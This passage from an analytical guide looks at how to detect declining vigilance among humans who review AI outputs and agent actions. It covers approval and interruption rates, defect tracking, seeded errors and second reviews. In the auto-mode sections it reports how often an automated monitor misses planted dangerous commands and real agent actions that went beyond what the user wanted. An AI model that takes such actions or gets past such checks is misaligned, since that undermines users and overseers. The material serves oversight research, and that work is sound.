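If reviewers were losing interest, their remaining comments might become vaguer or more repetitive. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, tested this on 10,104 line comments by the same group of reviewers. They used four standard measures: how varied the vocabulary was, how unpredictable the words were, how often a comment mentioned specific pieces of code, and whether it asked a question or proposed an action. None declined reliably with experience. Average comment length was also nearly the same in the first experience group (17.6 words) and the last (17.5).

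So reviewers wrote fewer comments, but the comments were no less substantial. A decline in substance would have supported habituation, but its absence doesn't refute it. A reviewer who skims nine pull requests and reads the tenth closely may write an excellent comment on the tenth, while the errors missed in the other nine leave no comments to analyse.

The follow-up did find a change with a different method. A language model turned each comment into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and the researchers compared the average position of each person's early and late comments. The distance was 0.444, compared with 0.330 when they shuffled the comments. They recommend this distance for monitoring habituation. However, a project that moved from building a login page to fixing its database would produce the same drift, because its reviewers would be discussing different things. The researchers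 also trained a classifier to recognise comments from the later half of a person's sequence. Its F1 score was 0.74, barely above the 0.71 it would have got by always answering "late". Even a high score would not have shown habituation, because comments can change over time for other reasons.

Yu, Liu and Zhang write that defect rates after merging would be the cleanest test of whether the code improved, but their dataset did not include those rates.

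### Approving more and interrupting more

A person who supervises an agent through a long task can approve each action in advance or let it work and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code users shift from the first to the second. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the tool run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among people with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. (A turn is the stretch of work between one instruction and the next stop.)

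An approval log would record only the first change, which would look like fading oversight. The interruptions suggest that at least some experienced users still watch what the agent does. But the number of interruptions doesn't measure how many errors users caught. In the company's sample, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of interruptions, and in 17% they stepped in because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other interruptions had nothing to do with a fault, as when a user had received enough help to continue alone. Anthropic also points out that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. It adds that the product requires manual approval by default, so some users may have just found the setting they wanted. People who reach 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start.

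The company's internal data are closer to what is needed for the running example, because they pair human interventions with a measure of results. Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The fall in interventions alone could mean that staff had stopped paying attention, but the higher success rate makes it more likely that they had less to correct. This evidence is not conclusive, because Claude judged both how hard the tasks were and whether they succeeded, and it might have counted a convincing but wrong result as a success. The figures also can't show whether staff caught a smaller share of the remaining errors, as happens in case C.

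How often people push back also depends on what they are asked to judge. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject only 3% of requests to carry out a single action but 39% of the plans Claude presents. Some of those rejections must come from users changing their minds rather than from errors. Still, a low rejection rate for single actions doesn't mean that users have stopped exercising judgement everywhere.

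### What developers say about approving

Surveys can reveal differences in reviewing habits that a log may not show. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default.

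A third of the respondents (33.6%) also said they had become less careful over time. This is the most direct evidence of habituation among the studies here, because respondents described a change in themselves rather than in the code. Salerno and colleagues think the true share is probably higher, since people may be reluctant to admit it. One interviewee said there was no way to go through all the requests, which again suggests workload as well as habit. The researchers warn tool designers not to treat repeated approval as a stable preference, because it may only reflect fatigue.

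People were also selective about when they took less care. Most respondents (76.6%) said they check more carefully when an agent asks to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and some interviewees relaxed when the agent worked in an isolated environment where it could do little harm. A rising approval rate for harmless actions in such an environment may be sensible. An organisation that tracks only one approval rate for all actions can't distinguish this from reviewers becoming less careful about deletions.

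Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that care in reviewing an agent's code did not carry over to approving its actions. Overall, 64% said they often approve at least one type of agent action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully review most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the others, a difference that could easily be chance. It was higher among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice (70%) than among those who knew of none (43%). People who use agents more may both hear about more incidents and approve more requests, but the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

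Most respondents (69%) agreed that reading code line by line could not keep up with what agents produce. Only 20% said they log or audit the agent's actions, so many teams may lack the records needed to analyze approvals. Both surveys relied on volunteers and self-reports, and neither measured whether people who approved code without close review missed more errors.

### Patterns over time

Several explanations could account for the same trend in approvals, but logs also record dates, names and the order of events, which can help tell the explanations apart. The table shows what to expect under each explanation if the tasks stayed the same.

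| What to look at | If the model improved | If reviewers check less |
|---|---|---|
| Dates of model releases | Corrections drop when the new model takes over | Corrections drift down between releases |
| Each reviewer's experience | New and experienced reviewers correct equally often | New reviewers correct more |
| Position within a session | No trend | Corrections fall as the session goes on |
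| Return from a break | No change | Corrections rise, then fall again |
| Defects found after approval | Fewer | More |

**Release dates.** A sharp drop in corrections on the day a new model takes over is hard to attribute to slow habituation. Reviewers could still have checked less because they heard the new model was better, so the best test is an update they don't know about. Teams also tend to adopt a new model gradually, which makes a sudden change harder to see. When He and colleagues looked for extra gains in output among AI users after three model releases, they also tested a date in August 2025 on which nothing had been released. The estimate for the false date was similar in size to some of the estimates for real releases, and none was statistically significant. By then few developers were still working without AI, so the comparison group was small. Without the false date and the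 comparison group, an analyst might have credited a release with a change that was already under way.

A smooth trend is weaker evidence than it seems that something besides better models is responsible. Anthropic found that its longest uninterrupted turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026 without jumps at model releases, and reasonably concluded that better models were not the only cause. In their follow-up, Yu and colleagues also found that approvals rose gradually. But they ordered the reviews by each reviewer's experience, not by date. A new model would reach one reviewer at the fifth review and another at the fiftieth, so a sudden improvement would look gradual once they combined everyone's reviews.

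Comparing a reviewer's early and late work can't separate the effect of the reviewer's experience from the effect of changes in the model. A team can avoid this problem by giving new and experienced reviewers random shares of the same month's outputs. If new reviewers correct 8% and experienced ones 4%, model improvement can't explain the gap, because both groups saw outputs from the same model. The team would still have to check whether the new reviewers' extra corrections were needed.

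A model does not improve during a review session, so if outputs arrive in random order and corrections fall steadily within each session, the reviewers must be responsible. In Anthropic's test with planted dangerous commands, people blocked about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Real sessions with an agent are harder to interpret, because the agent may explore at the start of a task and do routine work at the end.

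A correction rate that falls within sessions shows that reviewers tire, but not that they tire more than they used to. To check whether they do, a team can compare the correction rates for the first ten outputs of each session in the earlier and later periods. If reviewers corrected 9% of these outputs in both periods but the overall rate halved, longer sessions or faster tiring are more likely causes than a better model. If the rate for the first ten outputs also halved, either the model has improved or reviewers now start each session less alert.

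If corrections rise after a weekend or a holiday and then decline again, that would also suggest that the reviewers are changing rather than the model. A backlog of difficult cases could produce the same pattern, so it is better to compare reviewers who return on different days. Loss of skill or a settled belief that the model is reliable would not produce a recovery. The dataset used by Yu and colleagues includes the time of every review, which would allow this test, but they did not report one.

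**Approval streaks.** Yu and colleagues suggest that teams take a second look at long runs of approvals. A fixed limit on run length would mostly flag good models. A reviewer who decides each case separately and corrects 8% of outputs has about a 1.5% chance of approving the next 50 in a row. At a correction rate of 4%, the chance is 13%, whether the rate fell because the model improved or because the reviewer stopped reading. A more useful sign is a run much longer than the reviewer's own correction rate would predict, especially if the reviewer approved each output within seconds. Runs can also come from a batch of similar, easy tasks, so they are better for choosing which outputs to check again than for judging the reviewer.

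### Defects found after approval

The patterns so far concern what reviewers do, while defects that surface later are evidence about what they missed. Suppose one missed error in ten comes to light within 30 days. In the running example, the team would learn of about 20 errors from the first period's approvals, and from the later period's approvals about 10 in case A, 60 in case B or 40 in case C. A fall from 20 to 10 in a single month could be chance, but a rise to 60 almost certainly would not be.

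Searching for later changes to the same code is not enough to find these defects. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) followed merged agent pull requests for 30 days. They looked for later pull requests that were labelled as fixes and changed at least one of the same files, excluding files that change all the time. They found a possible fix for 22.9% of the merges. People and an AI judge then checked whether each possible fix repaired something the earlier change had introduced, which lowered the figure to 4.5%, about a fifth of the original. A team that skipped this check would mostly be measuring how often its files change.

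In the same projects and over the same months, the odds of a verified fix were 1.62 times as high for agent pull requests as for human ones. Half the fixes arrived in the first week. Because this compares two kinds of author, it can't show whether agent code was getting better or worse. A team could find out by applying the same steps to each month's approvals. Every month needs the same follow-up period, because recent approvals have had less time for defects to appear and would otherwise look like an improvement. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues dropped merges without a full 30 days of follow-up for this reason. They also cite a finding that 61.4% of agent pull requests have no recorded human review, so a defect in one of those doesn't count as something a reviewer missed.

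The choice of measure can reverse the result. In that study, Codex had the highest rate of verified fixes among the five agents, at 5.5%. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) instead counted how often developers reverted, or undid, a whole change over 90 days. They reverted Codex's pull requests about half as often as human-written ones, and Devin's about 1.3 times as often. Codex may produce many small faults worth repairing and few changes bad enough to remove, or the two samples may differ. A team that tracked only one of these measures could misjudge its reviewers.

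At the company with the doubled review load, reverts did not rise as a share of pull requests, and developers were no more likely to open a fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging AI-written code. He and his colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. It is also some evidence against the worst interpretation of the fall in written comments. But automated reviewers checked about 84% of pull requests by the end, up from 19%, and may have caught errors that people no longer caught. Both measures also miss defects that nobody has noticed or bothered to fix.

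Automated analysis can find faults in merged code without relying on someone to notice them. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) ran such a tool on 1,210 merged agent pull requests meant to fix bugs, and found that a successful merge was not a reliable sign of good code. Most of the problems the tool reported were poor style or structure, and larger changes had more of them. A team could run the same tool on code approved in both periods and compare the number of problems per changed line. The comparison would cover only the faults the tool can recognise, which are unlikely to include code that runs without errors but does the wrong thing.

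## Seeded errors: measuring how much reviewers catch

A team can measure how many errors reviewers catch by placing known errors among the real outputs and counting how many the reviewers correct. If they catch 40 of 50 seeded errors, the estimated catch rate is 80%, however often the AI is wrong. This is more direct than counting defects found after approval, which include only the missed errors that somebody later notices. Airports test baggage screeners this way, and Anthropic used a version of the method in 2026 to find out how carefully people read an agent's requests for permission.

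### The procedure

1. Choose the types of error to test. Past corrections, complaints and errors found long after approval are good sources. The team should record each seed's type, because catch rates can differ as widely as they did in the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues.
2. Make the seeds resemble real errors. The most realistic seed is an AI output that a specialist has found to be wrong. Otherwise, someone can take a correct output and change one detail, such as a date or a condition. A second person should confirm that the seed is wrong and that the change left no other trace.
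3. Insert the seeds at random and unannounced. A computer should pick the reviewer and the moment, and seeds should arrive in the same queue and format as everything else. Reviewers can know that the team uses seeds, but not when.
4. Record the decision. A seed counts as caught only if the reviewer rejects it or fixes the planted error. A reviewer who improves the wording but leaves the wrong figure has missed it.
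5. Remove every seed before release, including those that reviewers corrected. Seeds also have to come out of training data, stored reference answers and the ordinary review log. If the team in the running example left 290 seeds in the first period's log, the correction rate would appear to be 10% instead of 8%.
6. Calculate the catch rate and a confidence interval. If reviewers catch 40 of 50 seeds, the 95% interval runs from 67% to 89%. If they catch 20 of 50, it runs from 28% to 54%.

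The team should also insert some outputs that specialists have verified as correct. The share of these that reviewers change estimates the false-correction rate, *f*. Without this rate, a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score. With both rates, the team can use the earlier signal detection formulas to judge whether reviewers now want stronger evidence before correcting an output or have become worse at telling wrong outputs from correct ones.

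### How many seeds a team needs

The number depends on how small a change the team wants to detect. Suppose the team plants *n* seeds in each of two periods, and the true catch rates are *s*₁ and *s*₂, with an average of *s̄*. A standard approximation gives

*n* = [1.96·√(2*s̄*(1 − *s̄*)) + 0.84·√(*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₂(1 − *s*₂))]² / (*s*₁ − *s*₂)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, which is the chance of a false alarm when a team's catch rate has not changed. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which is the chance of detecting a change from *s*₁ to *s*₂. For catch rates of 80% and 40%, the formula gives (1.36 + 0.53)²/0.16, or about 22.3, which rounds up to 23 seeds.

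| Catch rates to tell apart | Seeds per period |
|---|---|
| 80% and 40% (case B) | 23 |
| 80% and 50% (case C) | 39 |
| 80% and 60% | 82 |
| 80% and 70% | about 290 |
| 80% and 75% | about 1,100 |

A few dozen seeds are therefore enough to detect the declines in cases B and C, but not the drop of about five points that rarity alone might cause in case A. Detecting that drop would take more seeded errors each month than the AI makes real ones.

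Detecting a change is also easier than measuring the catch rate precisely. If reviewers catch 18 of 23 seeds, the estimate is 78%, but the confidence interval runs from 58% to 90%. The approximation slightly underestimates how many seeds are needed when samples are this small, and a more cautious version of the test needs about 28 instead of 23.

These numbers apply to the whole team. To detect a fall from 80% to 40% in each of ten reviewers, the team would need 23 seeds per reviewer, or 230 per period. Each type of error that the team wants to follow separately would also need its own set of seeds. Each reviewer should get about the same share of the seeds in both periods, or a change in who reviewed them could look like a change in how well people review.

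Guidance from crowd work, where companies pay many people online to do small tasks, suggests rather different numbers. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites a rule of thumb that the number of test questions should equal the square root of the number of answers a worker gives. A reviewer who handles 1,000 outputs a month would get about 32 seeded errors, enough to reveal a collapse in the catch rate but not a drop from 80% to 70%. The rule is meant for estimating each worker's reliability, not for detecting changes over time.

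A team that starts seeding errors only after corrections have fallen can measure its current catch rate but not its earlier one, so it makes sense to start while the correction rate still looks normal.

### Anthropic's test of permission prompts

In Claude Code's auto mode, a language model checks the agent's actions and blocks those it judges dangerous, so users don't have to approve every step. Anthropic published a comparison of auto mode with human review in August 2026, when it announced that the mode would become the default on several plans.

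The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment instead of on their own projects, and they knew someone was evaluating them but not which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving it never ran anything dangerous.

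Testers blocked 143 of the commands, or 13.6% (95% interval 12% to 16%). The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat.

The check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers blocked six that the check allowed. That leaves 137 that both blocked and 110 that neither blocked. Having these testers review every command alongside the check would have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Testers caught 15% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so some planted commands were probably harder to recognise than others.

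#### Why the 97% approval rate proved little

The 97% approval rate that Anthropic reported alongside this test could not show how carefully people read the prompts. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is for a dangerous command, and users reject 2.9% of prompts for other reasons. The approval rate would be 97.0% if they caught every dangerous command and 97.1% if they caught none.

The planted commands also suggest that most real rejections have little to do with danger. If every rejection were a caught error, and users caught errors at the testers' rate of 13.6%, about 22% of all prompts would have to be dangerous, which is far too high to be plausible. Users probably reject most prompts because they change their minds or want the agent to take a different approach.

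The 39% rejection rate for Claude's plans doesn't show that people check them carefully either, since they may reject a plan just because they'd prefer a different one. To find out whether people check plans more carefully than commands, researchers would have to plant errors in plans too.

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the approval rate for permission prompts at 93%. If the company measured both approval rates the same way, rejections fell from 7% to 3% in about five months, a larger proportional drop than in the running example. The model may have proposed fewer bad commands, users may have read less carefully, or the mix of users and prompts may have changed. The planted commands can't show which of these happened, because a single test doesn't measure how the catch rate has changed.

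#### How far the result can be trusted

The testers missed most of the planted commands, but developers at work might do better. Testers had no project of their own to lose, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real harm. But knowing that someone was evaluating them might have made them more careful than usual. Their experience is unclear, since Anthropic calls them "paid developers" in a chart caption and "paid professional testers" in the text.

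Each tester saw only one planted command, which limits what the results can show about individuals. A catch rate of 13.6% could mean that about one tester in seven read every prompt and the rest read none, or that everyone read about one prompt in seven. In the first case a company could look for more careful reviewers, but in the second it would have to change the task. Planting several commands per tester would distinguish the two cases.

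The 17% and 5% figures also come from different people. Those who had seen 50 prompts before the planted command may have approved quickly from the start and so got through more prompts. Placing the command at random would not fully solve this if some testers never reached 50 prompts. The decline fits the earlier evidence on time on task, but its size is uncertain.

More importantly, Anthropic did not report how often testers rejected harmless commands. If they rejected 14% of those too, they could not tell dangerous commands from safe ones. The August comparison doesn't give a false-block rate for the automated check either. In the March evaluation, an earlier version of the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees, so it did not achieve its catch rate by blocking everything.

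Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. It published the test to support a new default, and it reports that auto mode users on its business plans ship about 25% more pull requests. An independent evaluation, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, used deliberately ambiguous tasks and found that auto mode missed a significantly larger share of dangerous actions than Anthropic had reported in March, particularly because some file edits went unchecked. This finding casts some doubt on the 89% figure but not on the 13.6%.

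The company's data from real sessions partly agree with the test. Among sessions its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, a model graded the harm, and people who used auto mode may have done different work from those who approved actions by hand.

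### Seeding in airports, hospitals and crowd work

At many airports, software adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, a practice called threat image projection. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that the projected images are used to make threats less rare, give screeners regular feedback and measure each screener's catch rate. Under European Union rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum rate must retrain and pass a test before returning to work. Screeners at the airport they studied caught 88% of the projected threats.

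The United States has a similar system, in which supervisors check each screener's results every month. In *Aviation Security*, Grover (2016) testified for the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that many results never reached the national database. In the 2013 fiscal year, nearly 14% of airports reported none. Officials said software problems with new X-ray machines had kept projection off for long periods at some airports. A team that seeds errors into AI outputs could lose its measurements in the same way after changing its review software, so it should check regularly that the seeded errors still reach reviewers.

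The mammography study by Evans and colleagues is closer to most AI review, because radiologists read finished images at their own pace. Inserting 50 cancers over nine months raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. The radiologists caught 70% of the inserted cancers (95% interval roughly 56% to 81%). In the later session, each of the 15 cancers that the practice had missed was found by at least one of the six readers, and seven were found by all six. This check matters because a missed seed is weak evidence of inattention if nobody could have found the error.

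The 50 normal cases made it possible to compare discrimination and threshold between the two settings. Radiologists wrongly flagged 20% of the normal cases in daily practice and 27% in the later session. By the earlier formulas, discrimination (*d*′) was about 1.4 in practice and 1.8 in the session, while the threshold was about 0.8 and 0.6. Both a stricter threshold and weaker discrimination may therefore have contributed to the missed cancers, but the estimates are rough and the difference in false alarms was not statistically significant.

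Crowd work projects use test questions mainly to decide whose answers to keep. *Swift Linked Data Miner* (2017) describes a task in which each set of questions included one with a known answer. Contributors who got it wrong lost their pay for the set, and the researchers discarded their other answers. The correct answer was "yes" for some test questions and "no" for others, so nobody could pass by always choosing the same one. The paper also cites advice to make 10% to 20% of the questions test questions. That would mean at least 1,000 seeds a month in the running example, far more than the team needs to detect a large fall in its overall catch rate.

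### Seeds that are easier than real errors

A catch rate measured with seeds is too high if the seeds are easier to find than real errors. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 projected threats, and the screeners judged 34% of them unrealistic. Some threats seemed to pass through other objects, and others were in places where no attacker would hide them, such as a gun on top of a small purse. Only 8% of threats inside bags looked unrealistic, compared with 65% of those among loose items in a tray. Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the measured catch rate probably overstates the share of real threats screeners would find.

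Anthropic's March evaluation of its automated check showed a similar pattern. The check missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data but 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the agent's user wanted. The second figure is imprecise (95% interval 9% to 30%), and the two sets contained different kinds of danger. Still, in most of the real misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. Seeded errors cannot test for that mistake if they are commands that would be dangerous whatever the user had said.

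One remedy is to use errors that reviewers have already missed. Some of the cancer images in the mammography study were taken one or two years before diagnosis. Radiologists had read them as normal, although the cancer was visible in retrospect. An AI team can build a similar collection from defects that surface after approval. It should also include other errors, or the seeds will be harder to catch than the average error.

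The mix of seeds matters as much as the difficulty of each one. In the earlier example with 700 obvious errors and 300 hidden ones, reviewers caught 95% of the obvious errors and 45% of the hidden ones, or 80% overall. If all the seeds were obvious, the team would measure a catch rate of 95%. If half were hidden, it would measure 70%. The team can instead calculate a catch rate for each type and weight it by that type's share of real errors:

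0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 45% = 80%

The correction log is a poor source for these weights because it underrepresents the kinds of errors reviewers often miss. In this example, hidden errors make up 30% of the errors but only 17% of the corrections. Weights taken from the log would give a catch rate of 87%. A thorough check of a random sample of outputs gives better weights.

Seeds that are somewhat too easy can still reveal a trend if their difficulty stays the same. Riz à Porta and colleagues make a similar point about comparing people, since screeners who find more projected threats also do better on a certification test. But if reviewers catch nearly every seed, they may become much less careful before the measured rate falls.

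A team could keep one set of seeded errors at a constant difficulty and make another from the current model's mistakes. If reviewers still catch 80% of the first set but their catch rate on the second falls from 80% to 50%, the model's errors have probably become subtler. If both rates fall, reviewers are probably checking less or have lost some of their skill.

### Seeds that reviewers recognise

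Reviewers who can recognise a seed will catch it without checking the rest of their work any more carefully. Suppose they catch 40% of real errors, as in case B, and recognise 30% of the seeds. They catch all the seeds they recognise and 40% of the others, so the measured catch rate is 58%. If they get better at recognising seeds over time, the measured rate could stay level while they miss more and more real errors.

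*A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021) warns that when a large batch contains only a few test questions, workers can collaborate to identify them and answer those more carefully. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) also cites evidence that such tests are vulnerable to collusion. Reviewers in the same office could share what they find even more easily, so a team should not send the same seeded error to several of them.

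Workers can also recognize test items from details unrelated to the task. *Ensuring Reliable Participation in Subjective Video Quality Tests Across Platforms* (2025) investigated 26 workers who had behaved suspiciously in earlier video quality tests. Their answers suggested that some had used information in the video files to identify the right response. After new test items removed this clue, the researchers rejected 38.8% of submissions. The remaining participants passed a second, hidden set of test items 97.5% of the time.

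The original test items had also failed to screen out ratings that led to the wrong conclusion. Lightly compressed videos scored about −1.9 on a scale where zero means no visible difference, although such compression should be invisible. With the new items, the score was about −0.1. In AI review, reviewers could similarly recognize a seeded error by an odd file name, an old date or the lack of a customer history.

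Evans and colleagues avoided this by giving each inserted mammogram a fictitious name and patient number and a suitable history. None of the 14 radiologists reported recognising an inserted case. Each saw only about seven in nine months, which must have helped. A team that uses far more seeds will find them harder to hide, and should occasionally ask reviewers which outputs they thought were planted.

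Tests can also leak through the people who run them. The US Transportation Security Administration had local staff send people through checkpoints with prohibited items. When an outside contractor repeated the tests at 40 airports, screeners at most of them did worse. According to Grover, the early results appeared to confirm officials' concern that the local tests had not stayed secret. Defense Daily reports that a later audit found the tests run by the agency's inspections office sound, but that the office responsible for screening operations could not ensure the quality of its own tests. An AI team's seeded errors should come from someone whose performance isn't judged by the results.

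A team that uses seeded errors for training needs separate ones for measurement. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, shared a set of successful attacks with Anthropic to help it improve its automated check, then tested the improved check on attacks Anthropic had never seen. It caught about half of the new attacks that the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Without the second set, Anthropic could not have known whether the check had improved generally or only on the attacks Apollo had shared.

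### The risk of releasing a seed

An organisation that plants errors may accidentally send one to a customer. The safest designs make planted errors harmless even if the organisation fails to remove them. In Anthropic's test, approving the dangerous command could not run it, because it existed only as text on the screen. In the mammography study, the inserted cases had no real patient waiting for a result, and the researchers blocked them from official interpretation. Radiologists who tried to enter a final abnormal report learned then that the case was a test.

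A team that reviews customer replies could do the same with invented customers whose messages have no delivery address. If it alters a reply to a real customer instead, it has to hold the reply after review and send the correct version, which adds a delay and a chance of error. A team that reviews code could use a copy of the program that nobody depends on. In each case, software should compare the number of seeded errors inserted with the number removed and stop releases if they don't match.

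Some outputs take effect as soon as a reviewer approves them, so a team can't intercept a seeded error that the reviewer misses. The team should not seed errors in such outputs on the live system. It can run the test in a copy of the system, but reviewers may behave differently if they know that nothing is at stake.

### Trust between reviewers and managers

Reviewers can agree to seeding without knowing when it will happen. Their agreement matters because they may reasonably feel that secret tests are a trap. All 14 radiologists in the mammography study gave written consent, and they still didn't recognise which cases had been inserted.

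American Banker reports that consultant Leigh Coney suggests planting errors periodically and sharing the results anonymously with the whole team. Coney also recommends asking reviewers how confident they are before and after they check an output. High confidence with a low catch rate would be a sign of complacency, which reviewers could discuss without singling anyone out.

Airport security is stricter and sends individual screeners for retraining. This may be justified where one missed bomb could kill hundreds of people, but it requires enough seeds to judge each person fairly. With five seeds a month, a reviewer who catches 80% of errors on average has about a 26% chance of catching three or fewer, so retraining everyone with such a score would include about a quarter of these good reviewers each month.

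Attaching consequences to individual scores also gives reviewers more reason to look for the seeded errors and tell each other which ones they are. A low score may not be the reviewer's fault. If the catch rate falls after each reviewer's queue doubles, the workload may be the cause, and retraining would leave even less time for the queue. Reviewers are more likely to tell managers about such causes if they don't expect to be punished for their results.

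### How seeding changes attention

Seeds also make errors more common, which can counteract the tendency to miss rare ones. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, which reports four experiments with university students. The basic task was to find a letter T among shapes resembling an L. In the first experiment, 10% of 250 ordinary displays contained a T. Students found a larger share of these Ts when 50 extra displays were mixed in, all containing a T and each followed by feedback, and false alarms stayed rare.

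In the second experiment, students looked for either a T or an O. When all the extra displays contained the same letter, students became better at finding that letter but not the other. When the extra displays included both letters, students improved more at finding the more frequent one.

Eye tracking in the third experiment suggested why. Students looked first at shapes that resembled the more frequently planted target, but the extra displays did not make them inspect more items before giving up. A reviewer who often meets seeded arithmetic errors may similarly check the numbers first without looking any harder for a missing warning. The measured catch rate for the planted type of error would then rise without any change in the catch rate for other errors.

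The fourth experiment compared extra displays with and without feedback. The results for both groups combined were:

| | Found without extra displays | Found with extra displays |
|---|---|---|
| Target in 80% of extra displays | 70.5% | 78.9% |
| Target in 20% of extra displays | 66.9% | 69.9% |

The second difference was not significant for the groups combined, though students who received feedback showed some sign of a benefit. Becker and colleagues conclude that the extra displays work mainly by making targets seem more common. They still recommend feedback, because it ensures that people notice the targets they missed. They also cite a study in which detection was higher at airports that used threat image projection and screeners found the work more engaging.

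The experiments used simple shapes, and what people learn from one realistic error may transfer more readily to others with a related meaning. Planting several kinds of weapon, for example, might make screeners more alert to weapons in general. Becker and colleagues leave this open. Until someone tests it with AI outputs, a team that wants seeding to improve its reviewers' work should plant many types of error and not expect much benefit for the types it leaves out.

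Improving attention takes many more seeds than measuring it. In the first experiment, the extra displays raised the share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%. In the running example, fifty seeds among 10,000 outputs would raise the error rate only from 10% to about 10.4%, too little to make errors seem more common. Reviewers might still become more careful because they know about the seeds.

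With a much more accurate AI, even a few seeds could distort the measurement. If the AI made only 10 errors in 10,000 outputs, 50 seeds would make errors six times as common. At the laboratory rate of four or five points for each doubling in error frequency, this could raise the catch rate by 10 to 13 points above what it would be without seeds. The team could reduce the distortion by spreading the seeds over several months, but would then take longer to notice a decline.

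Seeding at the same rate in both periods makes the comparison fairer. If a team doubled its seeds when a new model arrived, the extra seeds might lead reviewers to catch more errors, which could hide a decline caused by their trust in the new model. Feedback should stay the same too. A team that wants to use feedback to improve attention could give it to a random half of its reviewers and compare the two halves on seeds that neither half gets feedback on.

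## Second reviews and reversal rates

Seeded errors measure how well reviewers catch the mistakes that somebody thought to plant. An organisation can learn about the AI's actual mistakes by having a second reviewer, usually a more senior one, recheck some of the same outputs. The reversal rate is the share of first-review decisions that the second reviewer overturns.

### Overturned approvals and overturned corrections

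When a second reviewer rightly overturns an approval, the first reviewer had missed an error, so the share of approvals overturned estimates the missed-error rate, *m*. A correction that is rightly overturned was a false correction, meaning the first reviewer had changed a sound output. In Utah's prescription pilot, second physicians checked only decisions to withhold a renewal, so their reversals could reveal false corrections but not missed errors.

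Suppose that reviewers never change sound outputs (*f* = 0) and that the second reviewer is always right. Every error is then either among the corrections, which make up a share *c* of outputs, or among the approvals, where it adds (1 − *c*)*m*. This gives

*p* = *c* + (1 − *c*)*m* and *s* = *c*/*p*

In case B, reviewers corrected 4% of outputs and 600 of the 9,600 approvals were wrong, so *m* is 6.25%. The error rate is 4% + 96% × 6.25% = 10%, and the catch rate is 4%/10% = 40%. The table shows what a second review of 500 random approvals would typically find. The last column gives the 95% interval for the catch rate if the sample contained the expected number of errors, rounded to a whole number.

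| | Missed-error rate | Errors expected in 500 approvals | True catch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First period | 2.2% | 11 | 80% | 69% to 88% |
| Case A | 1.0% | 5 | 80% | 64% to 91% |
| Case B | 6.3% | 31 | 40% | 32% to 49% |
| Case C | 4.2% | 21 | 50% | 40% to 60% |

If reviewers do change some sound outputs, the organisation also needs *r*, the share of corrections that the second reviewer overturns. Only *c*(1 − *r*) of outputs are then real errors that reviewers caught, and the formulas become

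*p* = *c*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *c*)*m*, *s* = *c*(1 − *r*)/*p* and *f* = *cr*/(1 − *p*)

With both reversal rates, a team can distinguish a stricter threshold from weaker discrimination. In the earlier example from signal detection theory, the number of model errors stayed at 1,000 while the reviewer's catch rate fell from 80% to 56%, and either change could explain the drop.

| | Corrections | Approvals overturned | Corrections overturned |
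|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,250 | 2.3% | 36% |
| Stricter threshold | 650 | 4.7% | 14% |
| Weaker discrimination | 1,010 | 4.9% | 45% |

Overturned approvals roughly double in both cases. A manager who looked only at overturned corrections would think the reviewer with the stricter threshold had improved a lot.

### Random samples and appeals

These formulas work only if the second reviewer checks a random sample of all approvals. Many organisations already re-examine some decisions because a customer appealed or an unsure reviewer escalated the case. These cases are more likely than others to contain an error, so their reversal rate can't be used as *m*.

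The Board of Veterans' Appeals, which rules on disputes over benefits for American veterans, has data from both second reviews and court appeals. Its staff attorneys check a random sample of draft decisions every month. *VA Disability Benefits* (Curda, 2023), testimony for the Government Accountability Office, reports that they found errors in 144 of 1,779 drafts (8.1%) from cases under the Board's newer appeals process in the 2022 fiscal year. Yet between the 2019 and 2022 fiscal years, the court that hears appeals against the Board sent back all or part of more than 80% of the cases it received.

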